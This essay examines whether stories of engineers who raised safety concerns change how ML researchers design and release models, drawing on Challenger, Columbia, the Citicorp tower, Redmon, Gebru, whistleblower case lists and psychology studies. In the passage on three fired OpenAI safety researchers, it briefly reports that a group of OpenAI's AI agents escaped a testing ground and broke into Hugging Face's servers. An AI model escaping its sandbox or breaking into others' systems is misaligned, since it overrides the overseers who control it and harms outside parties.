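# Do stories of engineers who raised safety concerns change how machine learning researchers work?

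## What the claim says and how a story could reach a design decision

Ethics teachers, reading groups and AI safety advocates tell stories about engineers who raised a concern over an unsafe product, changed its design or refused to work on it. Some of them tell these stories to researchers in machine learning (ML), where programs called models learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They hope the researchers will design and release their own systems with more care. This assumes that hearing the stories changes how researchers work, which is easy to believe without checking because people have other reasons to enjoy stories about brave engineers.

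Suppose a researcher has trained a model that answers questions about medicines and plans to release it for public download on Friday. It does well on her tests, but they all concern adults, and she has never checked its answers about doses for small children. On Thursday evening she reads about an engineer who held back a finished product for months to fix a flaw that no customer had noticed. What would she have to do differently for the story to have worked?

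To count as changing the researcher's work, the story must lead her to a decision that bears on the risk and that she would not have made otherwise. She might postpone the release and test the model on children's doses, release it with a block on dosing questions, or give it only to hospitals that agree to check its answers. Being moved by the story or resolving to be more careful is not enough. Nor is a month's delay without any testing, because it would not protect children. A story could also lead her to hold back a model that was fine, and an honest assessment should count that as a harm.

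Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities for *That's important, but*. One, a PhD student working on language, had put a demo online alongside a paper and expected few people to use it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. After the release, the student spent nights debugging, answered critics on Twitter and eventually issued a disclaimer.

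### Stories and their rivals

An engineer story is a true account of a named engineer or researcher who raised a safety concern, changed a design or refused work. A harm story is an account, real or invented, of harm that a system did, with no engineer as its central figure. The distinction matters because the closest experiment on ML practitioners used harm stories. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short stories about the harm each participant's own system might do. (RAI is responsible AI, the name companies use for work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems.) In one sample story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps putting off its maintenance, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it. No engineer in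 the story objects, so readers learn what can go wrong but not what someone in their own job could do about it.

Either kind of story might affect design practice or release decisions. Design practice is how researchers choose data, objectives, tests and safeguards for a system, including a choice to leave children out of the tests. A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what limits to make a model, dataset or paper available, such as putting the medicines model online on Friday for anyone to use.

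Professional norms, incentives, required reviews and training can also influence the same choices, so anyone who credits a story with a change has to rule them out. A professional norm is an expectation about proper conduct, set out in a code or held by peers. An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to conduct, such as publication, funding, promotion, dismissal or legal liability. Required reviews are checks that a project must pass before funding, publication or release. They are similar to incentives because failing one brings a penalty. Training is organised instruction in recognising and handling ethical or safety problems, with or without case studies.

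Stories overlap with all of these. Readers learn something about norms when colleagues back the engineer. If the company fires the engineer, they learn something about incentives, possibly the opposite of what the storyteller intended. The overlap with training is even greater because much training already includes stories, so it makes little sense to ask whether stories work better than training. A fair comparison would be between training that includes engineer stories and the same training, at the same length, without them.

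The effect of stories can be hard to separate from the effects of other teaching methods. Pappas and Berne (2026), in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, taught 84 engineering undergraduates using narratives about ethical practice, long-lasting student teams, autobiographical writing and rehearsals of how to speak up. The students' average rating of how likely they were to speak up rose from 4.02 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. That is an effect size d of 0.61, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. Because every student was taught with all of these methods and there was no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the narratives, or even be sure that the course produced it.

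### From reading to a changed release

Several things have to happen after Thursday evening for the release to be safer. The researcher has to notice the risk, which means realising that her tests leave out children. She has to judge that it matters, decide to act even though it will delay her work, and then follow through. The organisation then has to accept the change, with no supervisor, co-author or product manager overruling her.

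Apart from the part about the organisation, this chain follows the psychologist James Rest, who named four components of moral action: moral sensitivity (identifying what is morally salient in a situation), moral judgment (identifying the right action), moral motivation (intending to do it) and moral character (acting on it). These definitions come from Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, which calls judgment "moral reasoning" and character "moral implementation". Acting is a separate component because a person can see the problem, know the answer and want to do right, and still fail through lack of time, anxiety or weakness of will. In Rest's model, the components interact rather than follow a fixed order, and a researcher who already intends to be careful may notice more. The chain simplifies this, but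 it keeps the important point that any component can fail even when the others do not.

Garcia and colleagues found a gain in one component without a gain in another. Fourteen science faculty in a fellowship met ten times over a year to discuss the value judgments in ordinary research, such as how strict a statistical threshold to use. Before and after the year, interviewers asked them about six dilemmas, including one about a student who wants to use someone else's unpublished data. The scientists brought up more values in the second interviews, which the team counted as greater moral sensitivity. Their moral reasoning, which the team graded by whether they appealed to personal gain, to rules or to wider ideals, did not improve. The gain in sensitivity calls for some caution, because people who have spent a year discussing values will probably mention them, and the study had no comparison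 group of scientists outside the fellowship. Garcia and colleagues also cite research on dental students in which skill at one component did not predict skill at another.

People who reason well about moral dilemmas are somewhat more likely to act well. Pappas and Berne, citing a 1994 chapter by S. J. Thoma, report that measures of moral judgment explain roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in moral behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4. Other factors account for most of the difference between people who act and those who don't.

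The 20 computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed fit this pattern. All of them said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Several agreed in general but exempted their own project. One language researcher thought that anyone wanting to produce fake news at scale would probably have used a different model. Others relied on their institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human participants, although US rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. These researchers already agreed that safety matters, so a story that only persuaded them of this would have changed very little.

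Rest's model describes one person, so it doesn't cover whether the organisation lets a change stand. In a university, the supervisor may decide. One interviewee told Do and colleagues about an adviser who turned down a research idea because it could be misused, and an adviser could just as easily approve such an idea. In industry, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that even relatively powerful software engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, and identified personal precarity and organisational incentives as limits. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and likewise concluded that practitioners often lack the support they need to deal with ethical problems. A story could therefore influence a researcher exactly as its teller hoped without preventing the release of the medicines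 model on Friday.

An engineer story, if it helps at all, might help by motivating the reader. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) make this case for stories of morally admirable people in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*. They say that debating invented dilemmas may sharpen judgment, but that the dilemmas are abstract and remote from everyday life, whereas a real person gives the reader a concrete goal to pursue. An engineer story might also help the reader act if it includes practical details, such as whom the engineer told first and what they put in writing. Some of the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues asked for something similar. One wanted a collection of common past problems, and another wanted examples of research groups that had handled consequences well. These requests are weak evidence that such examples would change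 anything.

If Han and colleagues are right about motivation, a researcher who has never noticed that her tests leave out children could finish the story determined to act but see nothing in her own work to fix. Harm stories look better suited to helping researchers notice such problems, since they show the reader a specific failure. Researchers may therefore need both kinds of story, though that is a guess from theory.

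### How close an outcome comes to practice

Studies of stories and ethics teaching measure success by very different outcomes. The table ranks six of these outcomes from the furthest from practice to the closest, using the medicines model as the example.

| Outcome measure | What it would look like for the medicines model |
|---|---|
| Liking the story | The researcher rates the story as gripping |
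| Test score | In a written exercise about somebody else's model, she spots the missing age group |
| Stated intention | She writes that she would delay a release to close such a gap |
| Harms listed | On an assessment form for her own model, she enters wrong doses for children |
| Reported action | Two months later she tells a survey that she ran extra tests |
| Visible change | The code contains the new tests, dated before the release, or the release terms exclude dosing advice |

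This order differs from the chain's, where a list of harms would rank below an intention to act because it shows only that she noticed something. It ranks higher here because she has to work on her own system to produce it, and a colleague can read it and argue with it, whereas a promise about a hypothetical release takes no effort to make. The ranking of these two is much more open to dispute than the top and bottom of the table.

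The older research relies mostly on test scores. In *The defining issues test and the four component model*, Bebeau reviewed studies of ethics education in the professions and found that most measured only moral judgment. The standard measure is the Defining Issues Test, in which people read dilemmas, such as whether to steal food from a hoarder, and rank the considerations relevant to each. An ML researcher could do very well on this test without ever thinking about children's doses.

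IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 software developers had felt regret over the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. People usually describe their intentions in a flattering way, so their conduct is unlikely to be better than these answers suggest. Experiments can also use stated intentions. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), participants worked through a business case about using AI, some read a randomly assigned opinion article about AI bias, and all then worked through a second case. Random assignment makes this a test of whether reading something changes a decision, but the decision is hypothetical.

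Nahar and colleagues covered several rows of the table with one group of 29 practitioners. They recorded exclamations of surprise, counted the kinds of harm that people listed for their own projects, and noted plans, such as one participant's idea of filtering abusive comments out of the training data. Two months later they asked 25 of the participants what they had done since, and nine replied. People who had changed something had more reason to reply, and nobody inspected the changes that the nine described. The team says the study captures short-term engagement and cannot establish lasting effects.

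The best example of visible change is a field experiment that used no stories. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 ML engineers, most of them students on an intensive course, build an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the details on a job application. Some engineers received only flawed training data. Others also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, either alone or with a plain-language paper on how to correct the flaw. Another group received better data. The experimenters then examined each algorithm's predictions for 20,000 new people.

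The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions, but it hardly reduced bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most recipients did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. A questionnaire asking whether the engineers now cared about bias, or found the paper useful, could easily have missed these effects.

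No study appears to have given ML researchers true stories about engineers and then examined what they designed or released. This is less surprising given that Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted only two controlled experiments among 161 empirical studies of responsible AI work. An answer has to be assembled from studies that each address part of the question. Nahar and colleagues studied readers similar to ML researchers but gave them a different kind of story. Han and colleagues used stories about admirable people, but their readers were undergraduates and middle school pupils, and the outcome was self-reported volunteering. Cowgill and colleagues studied ML engineers and directly examined what their algorithms did, but did not give them stories to read.

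## The engineers whose stories are told, and what changed afterwards

Teachers of engineering ethics have relied on two stories in particular. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart. William LeMessurier found a dangerous flaw in a skyscraper he had designed and reported it himself. *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, a 2002 paper by the architecture professor Eugene Kremer, lists the places where he had seen the skyscraper story praised, including two textbooks and an ethics website that presented it alongside Challenger.

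Anyone who wants to tell such a story to ML researchers should first check what the engineer did and when, comparing the taught version with documents and with the memories of colleagues who were there. They should also look for something that people later built, tested or released differently, and ask what else could have caused the change. Even an accurate story gives a researcher no reason to think that objecting works if the objection changed nothing.

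### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

At 8.45 pm on 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites joined a conference call about whether Challenger should fly the next day. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about how the cold would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas in. The forecast was colder than anything in the engineers' experience, and they recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

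*Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (Lynch and Kline, 2000) retells the next part as most engineers know it. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. The Thiokol group left the call to confer. Its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, opposed the launch but gave in when a more senior manager, Jerry Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

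Boisjoly had warned Lund in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. On the call he argued for a delay but admitted that he had no data to quantify the effect of cold. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add to Thiokol's reversal, nobody spoke. *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), points out that people called him a whistleblower only during the investigation, after the disaster. The host who introduced his MIT talk, *Engineering Ethics*, likewise said that his 1988 prize for ethical behaviour recognised what he did after the accident. A teacher can truthfully say that Boisjoly saw the danger, objected in writing and in person, and was right, but his objection did not delay the launch.

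The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose NASA as an example of an organisation breaking its own rules. She expected to find that the managers had overruled him because they put the schedule ahead of seven lives, as in the heroic version of the story, but documents in the National Archives changed her mind. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), first published in 1996, describes what she calls the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard in small steps that each look reasonable at the time, until the departure becomes the new standard.

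The O-rings are her main example. Hot gas was not supposed to erode them. When engineers first found erosion, they analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate the damage and let the shuttle keep flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that engineers then took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and that worse damage widened the range they thought of as normal. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. The engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but they gave the work low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. In the month before Challenger's last flight, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its reporting system.

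So the engineers had little evidence to present on the night of the call. Their chart linked cold to damage, yet the second-worst leak had happened on the warmest launch, at 75°F. To the managers, the argument failed the engineers' own standard of proof, and the same engineers had repeatedly certified the part. Lynch and Kline, who follow Vaughan closely, add that the managers on the call were engineers too. They interpret Mason's remark about hats as referring to an established way of deciding when the engineers could not agree.

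Lynch and Kline call the schedule-over-safety explanation mistaken, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated schedule and budget as real pressures on the decision, and thought that Mulloy's remark about April partly reflected concern about delay. Boisjoly believed that NASA had suddenly demanded proof that the launch was unsafe, when the rule had always been to prove that it was safe, and the Board agreed with him. Lynch and Kline reply that NASA routinely challenged every contractor recommendation, and that this felt new to Boisjoly only because Thiokol was now advising against a launch.

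Vaughan does not attack Boisjoly in her account. He was one of two engineers she thanked for teaching her how the joints worked, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. A careful teacher could keep him as the central figure and describe managers who believed, wrongly and under pressure, that the risk was acceptable.

The choice of version matters because it changes what the researcher with the medicines model would learn. The heroic version is a lesson in standing firm on Thursday evening, while Vaughan's is about what happened several months earlier, when the model first gave a wrong dose in testing. Perhaps she added a filter and wrote "known issue" in her notes, and later wrong doses went into the same category without anyone asking why they kept happening. Lynch and Kline want courses to teach engineers to notice such moments before anyone needs to be a hero. This might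 help computer scientists like those Do and colleagues interviewed, who overlooked their own projects, but Lynch and Kline did not test it.

### Columbia and an organisation that knew the story

By 2003 almost everyone at NASA must have known about Challenger, so the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, is a rough test of how much a famous story helps an organisation that knows it well. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch that January, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle during re-entry and killed seven people, the same number as had died on Challenger.

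The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. Foam had come off one part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA had come to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones and twice postponed the deadline for a fix, the second time until after Columbia's flight. NASA had made many of the changes recommended by the official inquiry into Challenger, but managers had undone them over the years, and budget cuts had again reduced the safety staff. The Board wrote that the causes of the earlier institutional failure "have not been fixed".

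The engineers in 2003 did much of what someone telling the Boisjoly story might hope for. After they saw the strike on film, they formed working groups without waiting for orders, and some worked through the weekend on the likely damage. One of them, Rodney Rocha, emailed his managers to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help in photographing the wing in orbit. Other staff had already asked the military for help, but a senior manager had the request cancelled within 90 minutes. A few engineers did hold back. When engineers at NASA's Langley centre were later asked why they had not taken their concerns to the shuttle's managers, they said that people "need to stick to their expertise". But most of the failure came at the last step between reading a story and changing a release, where the organisation has to accept what its engineers want to do.

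The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster* reports that NASA officials objected strongly to the comparison, arguing that since Challenger even junior employees could halt a launch by raising concerns in preflight reviews. The reform was real, but it did little to help engineers who needed photographs of a shuttle already in orbit. The Board also thought the number of reforms had made people at NASA more confident that the system was safe.

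Columbia shows that an organisation can know a story, reform itself in response and still repeat the pattern. It doesn't show that the story had no effect, because we can't know how NASA would have done without it. The shuttle flew 87 missions without a major incident between the two accidents, and some might have gone worse if nobody had remembered Challenger. The memory could also have done harm by drawing leaders' attention to the boosters and main engines, where the danger had been last time, and away from foam.

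Engineers can also know the story of an accident without having studied it. NASA had not used its past accidents to mentor new engineers, whereas the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session of the Navy's seminar on the accident. The seminar can't be credited with the programme's record of no reactor accidents, because there were none before 1996 either. The programme also encouraged minority opinions and kept technical authority separate from the managers responsible for budgets, and these practices may explain both the safety record and the seminar.

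### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

In LeMessurier's story, unlike in Boisjoly's, somebody fixed the problem. The 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan stands on four tall piers, one under the middle of each side instead of at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978, a year after the building was completed, LeMessurier worked out that wind blowing against a corner would put much more stress on the diagonal steel braces than he had allowed for. The contractor had also bolted the braces together instead of using the stronger welds in the drawings. LeMessurier concluded that the kind of storm expected once every 16 years would probably break a joint on the thirtieth floor.

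He told the architect, his insurer and the bank that owned the tower. Welders fixed two-inch steel plates over hundreds of joints at night, while the bank's staff used the building by day. The work was unfinished on 1 September, when a hurricane approached New York and then turned away. The public learned the full story only in 1995, from Joe Morgenstern's article in *The New Yorker*. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* shows how teachers present the case. It has a part on "Accomplishing the Repair Without Causing Panic" and ends with one on his reputation.

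Kremer objects most strongly to the secrecy. The bank told the press that the tower was in no danger and that the extra steel was a precaution. The one true detail in the announcement was some new data on wind speeds, which LeMessurier supplied. He declined to tell a trade magazine whether the bracing was necessary. He later recalled, in an account from MIT, that a newspaper strike then silenced the reporters who had grown suspicious. Officials drew up plans to evacuate 156 city blocks but did not tell the people who lived and worked there. In 1995 LeMessurier defended these "white lies" as entirely moral because they avoided terrifying people needlessly. When the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a very similar case in 1998, it accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern but rejected withholding critical information for a long period from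 thousands of people at risk.

Former colleagues dispute other parts of his account. LeMessurier said that he studied quartering winds and learned about the bolts only after the tower opened. Robert McNamara, the managing principal for the project in LeMessurier's office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had looked at quartering winds early on and decided that they did not govern the design, and that the two men had discussed the change to bolts before the firm approved it. McNamara had his own reputation to protect and was writing more than twenty years after the event, so his account is not conclusive. If he is right, the story is less flattering to LeMessurier, because he was correcting a problem that he had earlier considered and dismissed.

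Some newer evidence comes from a book by Michael Greenburg, an attorney and popular historian, who used LeMessurier's private file and Morgenstern's interview notes. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in an engineering trade magazine, concludes that the book takes away some, but not all, of the credit LeMessurier earned by admitting his error. Greenburg also found that Diane Hartley, the engineering student whose questions helped reveal the problem, never spoke to LeMessurier, although in the usual version of the story a student telephones him.

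Even the danger to the Citicorp tower is open to question. Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his colleagues applied modern methods to wind-tunnel data from a tower of similar proportions. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the history of the repair might need re-examining. Duthinh went further in NIST's *Blown Away*, writing that strengthening the braces "would have been unnecessary". He later saw data from tests on a model of the Citicorp tower itself. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh explains that LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two face winds, both at full strength at once, which doubles the stress in some braces. Real winds do not peak on both faces together, and Duthinh argues that engineers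 need not design for the combination that alarmed LeMessurier.

Computers in 1978 were not powerful enough to run Duthinh's calculations, so LeMessurier's decision to repair the tower may have been right given what he knew. But a teacher who says that LeMessurier saved a neighbourhood from a falling skyscraper is claiming more than engineers can now support. An assessment of such stories has to allow for false alarms, and this may have been one. An unnecessary repair would have wasted money and caused some sleepless nights, whereas wrongly leaving the tower alone could have killed thousands of people.

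LeMessurier's report to the owner led directly to the steel plates, a visible change to one building, but the change did not spread to the rest of the profession. According to Engineers Ireland, he did not set out at the time to change the New York building code, and he never released the internal report or the wind-tunnel tests. In April 1995, weeks before *The New Yorker* published the story, he discussed the tower at length in a paper for fellow engineers without mentioning the crisis. An ML researcher who followed his example would fix the medicines model quietly, tell the hospitals that the update was routine and let other developers go on making the same mistake.

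### Researchers in machine learning

Stories from ML itself have the advantage of being about people who do the same kind of work as the readers. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast system for finding and labelling objects in images. In 2018 he ended the paper on YOLO's third version with worries about surveillance and military use. In February 2020 he said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore these uses. His statement is good evidence of why he left, and giving up a successful line of research is clearly a refusal of work.

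Others kept developing YOLO. Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released a fourth version two months later, the company Ultralytics released a fifth that June, and more have followed. Redmon had made his code public, so he could not have stopped them. The field may have lost some good ideas when he left, but there is no sign that his leaving made the system safer or harder to misuse. His story might be more useful to a researcher who has not yet released anything. If she stops working on the medicines model after people have downloaded it, they will still have their copies.

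Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In late 2020 managers asked her to either withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. The paper appeared the following spring.

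AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, includes Gebru among its six case studies of named people. It lists public and regulatory scrutiny and "internal policy and structural changes" as the outcome, but does not mention a change to any model. Google announced a conversational language model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and did not open a chatbot based on it to the general public for almost two years. Nothing public appears to connect this delay with Gebru's objections, and fear of embarrassing answers or of damage to the search business would explain it equally well.

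The AIWI collection reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company concerned, but it counts public scrutiny as an impact. The count is lower if it includes only changes to a product or its release.

| Person and company | Outcome according to AIWI | Change to a product or release |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Influence on policy, including a California law; scrutiny | None listed |
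| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Recall of two million vehicles; two legal cases won; scrutiny | Yes |
| Jack Poulson, Google | End of a product; scrutiny | Yes |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Changes to internal policy and structure; scrutiny | None listed |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Influence on EU and UK laws; scrutiny | None listed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Changes to a product | Yes |

Three out of six is still a respectable number, but the changes in all three cases have other possible explanations. The US road safety regulator had been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system since 2021, well before newspapers published Krupski's documents. Poulson was one of many Google employees who protested against the company's plans. Jones complained about violent and harmful pictures from an AI image generator, first inside Microsoft and then to regulators and the public, so the company may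 have been responding to the publicity. AIWI compiled the cases from public information and invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment. Jones's case looks the most promising of the six for an engineer story because the product changed and, according to AIWI, he still works at Microsoft. Anyone telling it would first need to find out what Microsoft changed and when.

The most recent case is the hardest to use. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was public by 2 October, when Tech Times UK published *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). An Associated Press story that ABC News ran a week later, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive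 information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not described the breaches in detail.

The researchers reject this. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. METR was investigating an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the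 company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential material while trying to make a system safer, but outsiders cannot yet tell. Neither news report describes a model that OpenAI redesigned or held back because of the three researchers, though such a change may not be visible after two months. If OpenAI does admit more outside monitors, the break-in at Hugging Face and METR's report on it would be obvious alternative explanations for that decision. For now, a teacher can say that three safety researchers lost their jobs and that the two sides disagree about why. A teacher who says they were fired for raising safety concerns should attribute that view to the researchers.

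### Which cases become stories

All these cases became famous for reasons that have little to do with how objections usually turn out. *Whistleblowing*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, suggests that whistleblowing attracts so much attention because it dramatises the moral situation of many engineers. An engineer whose manager agrees to fix a problem the day after she mentions it has done more good than Boisjoly was able to do, but there is no story to tell. The adviser in Do and colleagues' interviews turned down a risky research idea, and we know about it only because an interviewer happened to ask.

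Students also hear only about engineers whose warnings came true. Hans Mark, a deputy director of NASA until shortly before the Challenger accident, took part in 12 launch decisions. Lynch and Kline report that each time, some engineers opposed the launch because they feared that a component would fail catastrophically. NASA delayed some of the flights and went ahead with others, and no crew died. Those engineers may have been wrong, or right about a risk that happened not to materialise, or responsible for a delay that prevented an accident. A researcher who learned from Challenger alone would overestimate how often a worried engineer is correct, and could hold back many harmless models as a result.

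Stories are also easier to find when the engineer suffered for speaking up. Someone who loses a job and goes to the press leaves letters, interviews and perhaps a court case behind, while someone who wins an argument in a meeting may leave only a line in the minutes. AIWI searched public information and found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or major technology companies, of which it has published 22. This search could not have found concerns that companies resolved without publicity. Readers of such collections may conclude that speaking up ends careers, although AIWI notes that many of its whistleblowers founded organisations or stayed in the field. Lynch and Kline think that tragic figures like Boisjoly rarely make students want to live as they did. They offer no data, but experiments on heroes whom readers cannot relate to are consistent with their view.

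Sometimes the selection happens within a single case. Diane Hartley was an undergraduate when she raised her questions about the Citicorp tower, and for years people told the story without her name. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2012) describes a dinner at which her former professor, David Billington, told her she was most likely the student in the story, because he knew of no other engineering student in New Jersey with a connection to the tower. What she did is much easier to imitate than what LeMessurier did, because she asked an awkward question about somebody else's design and left others to work out the answer.

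Anyone collecting stories for ML researchers could correct for some of this by starting with decisions instead of famous people. A company's list of delayed releases would include objections that were mistaken and objections after which nobody lost a job. Even NASA's history contains such cases. Between its two disasters, the agency stopped launches, sometimes for months, to repair faulty wiring and cracked parts in the shuttle's tie rods. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions these repairs in passing, without naming the people who found the faults.

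## Which kinds of exemplar move readers to act

Psychologists use the term moral exemplar for a person whose good conduct others might copy. Several have run experiments on which exemplars people copy. They used volunteers, donors and historical heroes rather than engineers, and usually measured volunteering or giving to charity. The results still bear on whether someone collecting engineer stories should choose a famous engineer who lost a career or an unknown one who added a test before a release.

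### Three ways an exemplar might work

Han and colleagues draw on three explanations of why reading about a good person might change how the reader acts. One is that people learn by watching others. Experiments by the psychologist Albert Bandura in the 1960s suggested that children pick up moral behaviour from the people they observe. Likewise, a researcher who reads about an engineer testing a model on children's doses might learn that people in her job do this and that their colleagues approve.

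Another explanation is moral elevation, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's name for the uplifted feeling people get when they see unexpected goodness. People who feel it often describe a glow in the chest and say the feeling makes them want to do good themselves. The remaining explanation is comparison. The reader sees that she falls short of the person in the story, feels something like envy, and tries to match that person.

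If stories motivate readers through elevation, the most extraordinary deeds should move them most, but if they work through comparison, readers need to feel they could close the gap between themselves and the exemplar. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Lockwood and Kunda in which outstanding students motivated others more when those others still had time to catch up before graduation. Researchers therefore distinguish two features of a story. Attainability is how feasible readers think it would be to do what the person did, and relatability is how similar they think the person is to themselves.

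### When readers resent the exemplar

Some of Haidt's evidence came from asking people to recall a time when they had seen humanity's better nature. Monin (2007), in *Holier than me?*, objects that this invites happy answers, much as asking people about someone they fancy would exaggerate how much love there is in the world. He wanted to know how people react when faced with someone more moral than they are.

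Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, studied how people who had just gone along with something dubious judged someone who refused. In one task, participants played detective and picked the most likely burglar from three photographs. The descriptions made the only black suspect look guilty, with a criminal record and no alibi (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). Participants then saw a form, supposedly from another participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. Observers who had not done the task tended to prefer the one who refused, while participants who had already accused the black suspect tended to prefer the one who had also accused him.

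Monin thinks that a rebel can threaten such people by making them feel morally inferior, wonder whether what they did was wrong, or imagine that the rebel looks down on them. The imagined reproach may matter most, because it can hurt even people who see nothing wrong with their conduct. People protect themselves by questioning the rebel's motives, treating the rebel as well-meaning but naive, or simply deciding that they don't like the person. An ML team might say that a colleague who held back a model wanted attention, or had no idea how products get finished.

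The evidence for this is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the 2008 experiments, puts the gap among people who had done the detective task at d = 0.71 in one experiment and 0.61 in the next. The first was not statistically significant. The review also argues that the original results cluster suspiciously close to the usual threshold for significance. A replication with 75 people online found a gap in the same direction, but if there were no real effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten. Monin complained that nobody had consulted him and that the replication had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a replication database, lists this replication and one other as failures.

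The participants also rated only how much they liked and respected the rebel, so we don't know whether the resentful ones behaved any worse afterwards. Monin himself says a threatening comparison might make people unhappy but still improve their conduct.

If the effect is real, how readers respond to a story about an engineer would depend on what they have already done. A student who has never released a model is like the observers, and can admire the engineer without feeling criticized. A researcher who released a medicines model last month without testing it on children's doses is like the people who had already accused the suspect. A story that students like could therefore irritate the researchers whose practice most needs to change. Monin adds that people who resemble us are more threatening than people we can dismiss as different, which is a problem for the idea that stories about peers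 will work best.

### The Korean volunteering experiments

The best evidence for attainable exemplars comes from two experiments by Han and colleagues in Seoul. In the first, they randomly assigned 59 undergraduates to read five stories about attainable volunteering, five about unattainable volunteering, or five news items with no moral content. Both sets of volunteering stories described the same students and differed only in the hours they gave. One student tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in the attainable version and about 15 hours in the unattainable one. The team had set the limits at three and nine hours a week by asking 35 other students how much time they could give.

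Six weeks later, 54 of the participants reported how much they had volunteered in the past month. They had to name the organisation and give dates, and the researchers checked that the organisation existed and the dates made sense. This is more reliable than a bare questionnaire, but the researchers didn't confirm with the organisations that the students had volunteered.

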